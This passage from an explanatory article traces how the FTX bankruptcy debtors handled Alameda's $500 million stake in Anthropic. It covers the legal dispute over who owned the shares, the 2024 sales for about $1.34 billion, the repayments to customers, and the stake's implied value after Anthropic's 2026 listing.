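Such claims can be much more complicated when the original payment was in cryptocurrency, because its value can change. In litigation over the failed crypto lender Celsius, the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York had to work out what recipients owed if the coins they received had since risen or fallen in price. Anthropic received dollars, so its later growth would not obviously have increased what it owed.

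The administrators treated some of Alameda's other investments differently and sought the money back. Modulo Capital, a hedge fund, agreed in 2023 to return about $404 million. In June 2023 the debtors sued K5 Global and its founders for about $700 million. In September 2025 the trust that had taken over the debtors' claims sued Genesis Digital Assets, a cryptocurrency miner, for about $1.15 billion, alleging that Alameda had paid hugely inflated prices for its shares. Nearly half of that money had gone to two of the miner's co-founders in exchange for their shares. In each case the administrators had more to gain from recovering cash than from keeping what Alameda had bought, whereas with Anthropic they had more to gain from keeping the investment.

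Whether Anthropic should have returned the money is a separate question from whether a court could have forced it to. The argument for returning it is that the company benefited from a theft, however innocently. Alameda's $500 million was about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, and it paid for research when the company was small. Anthropic's founders and other shareholders gained from that research, which FTX's customers had never chosen to fund.

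The argument against repayment is that Anthropic had already given shares in exchange for the money. If it had returned the $500 million and the estate had kept the shares, creditors would have received the value of both. Similarly, the law usually lets an honest shopkeeper keep stolen cash that a thief has spent in the shop, because otherwise nobody could safely accept cash from a stranger. This protection doesn't usually extend to stolen goods, so an honest buyer of a stolen painting usually has to give it up. The moral case for repayment is much stronger against the charities and political campaigns that received customers' money as gifts, because they gave nothing in return that the estate could sell.

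## Who owned the shares, and where did the sale money go?

Anthropic kept the $500 million Alameda had invested, and the FTX debtors held the shares. In early February 2024, the debtors asked the US Bankruptcy Court in Delaware for permission to sell them. The stake had fallen to 7.84% of Anthropic but was worth more than $1 billion. A small group of FTX customers objected that the shares did not belong to the debtors.

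A lot of money depended on who was right. Suppose Alameda spent $100 of customers' deposits on Anthropic shares that later sold for $267, matching the investment's actual rate of return. If the customers were ordinary creditors, FTX owed them $100, perhaps with interest, and the rest went into the estate, the pool of property used to pay all creditors. If the shares had been held for the customers all along, the customers were entitled to the full $267.

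### The motion and the objection

The debtors had first tried to sell in June 2023 but paused after bidders had spent months examining the deal, cryptonewz (2024) reported. This time they asked to sell the shares in portions, at different times and by different means, without filing a new motion for each sale. In a filing quoted in The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*, the debtors argued that shares in young AI companies could be volatile and that they might have little time to sell while demand was high.

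Sunil Kavuri, two other individuals and a company called Noia Capital objected on 16 February. They said they did not want to block a sale that raised the most money. But FTX's terms of service left title to customers' assets with the customers, so the objectors argued that shares bought with those assets were also held in trust for customers. They had in mind a constructive trust, in which a court treats property bought with someone's misappropriated money as held for that person.

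The customers based their argument on the Bankruptcy Code. Section 363(b)(1) lets debtors sell "property of the estate", which implies that they can't sell anyone else's. Section 541(d) covers property that a bankrupt company owns only on paper. For example, if the company holds a house in trust for a child, the estate gets legal title to the house but not the child's right to it. The customers said Alameda held the Anthropic shares for them in the same way.

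The customers also said that secret private sales would deprive them of a right under section 363(k). That section usually lets a creditor with a lien on property (a right to be paid out of that particular property) bid what it is owed instead of cash when the property is sold. For example, someone owed $100 against a car can bid $100 for it without paying anything. If the court allowed a sale anyway, the customers wanted the money kept in a separate account until someone decided whose it was.

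The customers' argument had several gaps. Their contract was with FTX Trading, which ran the exchange, while the shares belonged to an Alameda company. Keeping title to a deposit does not automatically give a customer title to what a third party buys with it, so the customers still needed a court to impose the trust. They also wrote that there was "no dispute" that the debtors held only legal title to customers' assets, although they had sued two weeks earlier to have a court decide that question.

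In their objection, the customers' lawyers quote the debtors on "comingled and misappropriated funds" (docket 1727, paragraph 4), but the quoted words do not name any investment. The lawyers added the reference to Anthropic themselves, presenting the remark as an admission about ventures "such as the Assets" (the Anthropic shares). The debtors' words may well cover Anthropic, but the quotation alone does not establish that.

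Tracing was the biggest obstacle to the customers' claim. Easton had traced the money to customers as a group, but almost no individual customer could show that their own deposit had paid for the shares. In *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924), a case about the original Ponzi scheme, the US Supreme Court treated victims who could not trace their money as ordinary creditors and stressed that they should share equally. FTX's customers could answer that they were claiming the shares for all customers, not competing with one another. A trust for all customers would then mainly have left less for others whom the companies owed, such as Alameda's lenders.

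The liquidators of FTX Digital Markets, an affiliate in the Bahamas, had already tried to get a Bahamian court to decide whether, under the terms of service, customers had trust claims or were ordinary unsecured creditors, according to INSOL World (2024). The debtors then settled with the affiliate and, in January 2024, filed FTX's *Debtors’ Motion for Entry of an Order* (2024), asking the Delaware court to approve the deal.

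### The compromise

At the hearing on 22 February, Judge John Dorsey approved the sale process after the two sides agreed that the order would include wording about creditors' rights. The customers could later claim a share of the proceeds, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX secures court approval to sell 8% Anthropic stake*.

The customers did not get the separate account. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the debtors, told Dorsey that the Anthropic money would go into "blended unsegregated accounts" with the money from everything else, The Block reported. He argued that any right the customers might have to the Anthropic money was no different from their right to the proceeds of any other asset.

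Dorsey did not decide who had owned the shares. His order of 29 February let the debtors sell them "free and clear", meaning that the buyers would not inherit anyone's claim. The customers could still argue about the proceeds, but nobody set any money aside for them. Courts had allowed such sales before when people claimed a constructive trust, as long as the claims attached to the proceeds, and Kavuri and colleagues had cited one such case themselves.

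### The buyers

The debtors announced the first sales on 22 March 2024, for $884 million in total. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, agreed to buy 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. ATIC is associated with Mubadala, an investment company tied to the Abu Dhabi government. Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, agreed to buy nearly $100 million of shares, and Fidelity funds just over $44 million. The Ford Foundation, several small investment vehicles and at least one private individual also signed the sale agreement.

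Other buyers could still bid until the court approved the deal with Clifton Bay Investments, the renamed Alameda company. If a new bidder offered more per share, the debtors could take shares away from the lowest bidders unless those bidders raised their own price.

The debtors sold the remaining shares later in 2024 for about $452 million. The biggest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, bought $135 million worth. Both sales were at about $30 a share and together raised about $1.34 billion.

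The buyers paid $1.34 billion in total, and Jane Street's purchase in March was about a thirteenth of that. Grigera Naón mistakenly attributes the entire sum to Jane Street and puts its likely windfall at $35 billion. That figure also matches the value of the whole stake at $78 a share, the top of the price range for Anthropic's stock market listing.

### What customers received

The sale money went into the bankruptcy estate, which the debtors expected to total between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion. The Anthropic shares accounted for about 8% to 9% of that.

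The fight over ownership ended in a settlement. In October 2023 the debtors announced a proposed deal with the official creditors' committee and groups representing customers. Customers would be paid through the bankruptcy instead of litigating over which assets were theirs, and would together receive more than 90% of the money available to creditors. The debtors turned the deal into a full plan for dividing the estate, which they revised in August 2024 as FTX's *First Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan* (2024). Most customers who voted supported the plan, and Dorsey confirmed an amended version in October 2024. Customers therefore benefited from the Anthropic sale as creditors, and no court had ruled that the shares or the proceeds belonged to them.

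Under the plan, each customer's claim was the dollar value of their account on 11 November 2022, the petition date, as the Bankruptcy Code requires. The plan added interest at 9% a year. Using the petition-date value angered many customers, because cryptocurrency prices had been very low when FTX collapsed and had since recovered.

A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange, for example, had a claim for $16,872. Claims of $50,000 or less could go into a fast-track group, which the estate started paying in February 2025 at about 119% of the claim, covering the full amount plus interest. The customer would have received about $20,100. Bitcoin was then trading at around $95,000, so the payment would have bought about a fifth of a bitcoin.

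Kavuri had campaigned for customers to get their cryptocurrency back instead of dollars, but FTX did not have it. The debtors said that at the time of the collapse the main exchange held only 0.1% of the bitcoin its customers believed it held. To repay customers in bitcoin, FTX would have had to buy nearly all of it at the new price, with money that other creditors were also waiting for.

Customers with larger claims waited longer. The estate paid more than $5 billion in May 2025 and another $1.6 billion that September. By then, customers of the main exchange who were not in the fast-track group had received 78% of their claims, and customers of its American affiliate, FTX US, had received 95%.

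### The forfeiture order

Kaplan's $11.02 billion forfeiture order against Bankman-Fried could in principle have given the government a claim to the Anthropic shares that competed with the estate's, but the order is a money judgment, a sum he personally owes the government. Prosecutors can also seize particular assets linked to a crime, as they did with about 55 million shares in the trading company Robinhood.

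They do not seem to have taken the Anthropic shares or the proceeds. The debtors signed the first sale six days before Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried. In the agreement, Clifton Bay Investments promised buyers that it owned the shares free of other people's claims, apart from transfer restrictions. The second sale followed the sentencing, and the money from both went to the estate.

### The stake after Anthropic's listing

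Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) gives a value of $43.28 billion for the 44.54 million shares that the debtors had sold.

At $97.17 each, 44.54 million shares would be worth $4.3 billion, a tenth of the reported $43.28 billion. A stock split explains the gap. Anthropic split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The debtors had sold preferred shares, which are a different class but normally convert into common stock on terms that adjust for a split. Each share from 2024 would then correspond to ten at the listing, or about 445 million in all, worth the reported $43.28 billion.

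| | Price per share at the time | Price adjusted for the split | Value of the whole stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda's purchase | About $11.23 | About $1.12 | $500 million |
| The debtors' sales, 2024 | About $30 | About $3 | $1.34 billion |
| First day's close, 2026 | $97.17 | $97.17 | $43.28 billion |

On the same basis, the shares Jane Street agreed to buy in March 2024 would have been worth about $3.2 billion at the close, if it kept them all.

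EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much larger value for the stake by applying 7.84% to a possible $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic, while noting that this ignores later dilution. The estimate is much too high because Anthropic issued a great many new shares after early 2024, so the same holding became a smaller fraction of the company. The price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) went up to $78 a share, which would value the company at roughly $1.4 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, of which the holding's 445 million would be only about 2.5%.

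Even $43 billion is a value on paper. Early investors often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, and selling 445 million shares at once would probably push the price down.

### Did the estate sell too early?

The shares closed their first day of trading at about 32 times what the debtors had sold them for. Basis Desk lists other sales that look bad in retrospect. In 2023 the debtors sold a stake in Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for the $200,000 it had cost. SpaceX later reportedly agreed to buy Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion. The debtors also sold at least 25 million tokens of the cryptocurrency Solana at around $64 each in 2024, and the price reached $293 the following January.

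These judgements depend heavily on when someone makes them. The Solana sale looked like a terrible mistake in January 2025, but by 20 November 2026 Solana had fallen back to $68.50, only a little above the price the debtors got.

The debtors sold the Anthropic shares at a reasonable price for the time. Reported valuations of the company in early 2024 ranged from $15 billion to $18.4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024). At those valuations, the 7.84% stake was worth between $1.18 billion and $1.44 billion, and the debtors received $1.34 billion for it. The shares had been worth about $500 million when FTX collapsed, so the debtors had already gained a lot by waiting.

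There was good reason to sell the shares rather than hold them for a further rise. Customers' claims were fixed in dollars, so a fall in Anthropic's value could have left them short, while a large rise would have helped them only until they had been paid in full with interest. Under the usual order of payment in a bankruptcy, any surplus would then have gone to lower-ranking claimants and eventually to FTX's shareholders. Keeping the shares would therefore have left customers with most of the risk and little of the possible gain, much as Alameda's original purchase had.

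A more reasonable criticism is that the debtors did not have to sell everything. They held $6.4 billion in cash before the first sale and had told the court they expected to repay customers in full. They did not start paying until February 2025, so they could have kept some of the shares for most of a year without delaying repayments. In March 2025 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, more than three times the highest figure reported when the debtors got permission to sell. Nobody could have counted on that in 2024, but the debtors had asked for the flexibility to sell in portions and at different times. Creditors had not yet voted on the plan, so customers could still have bargained for a share of any later gain.
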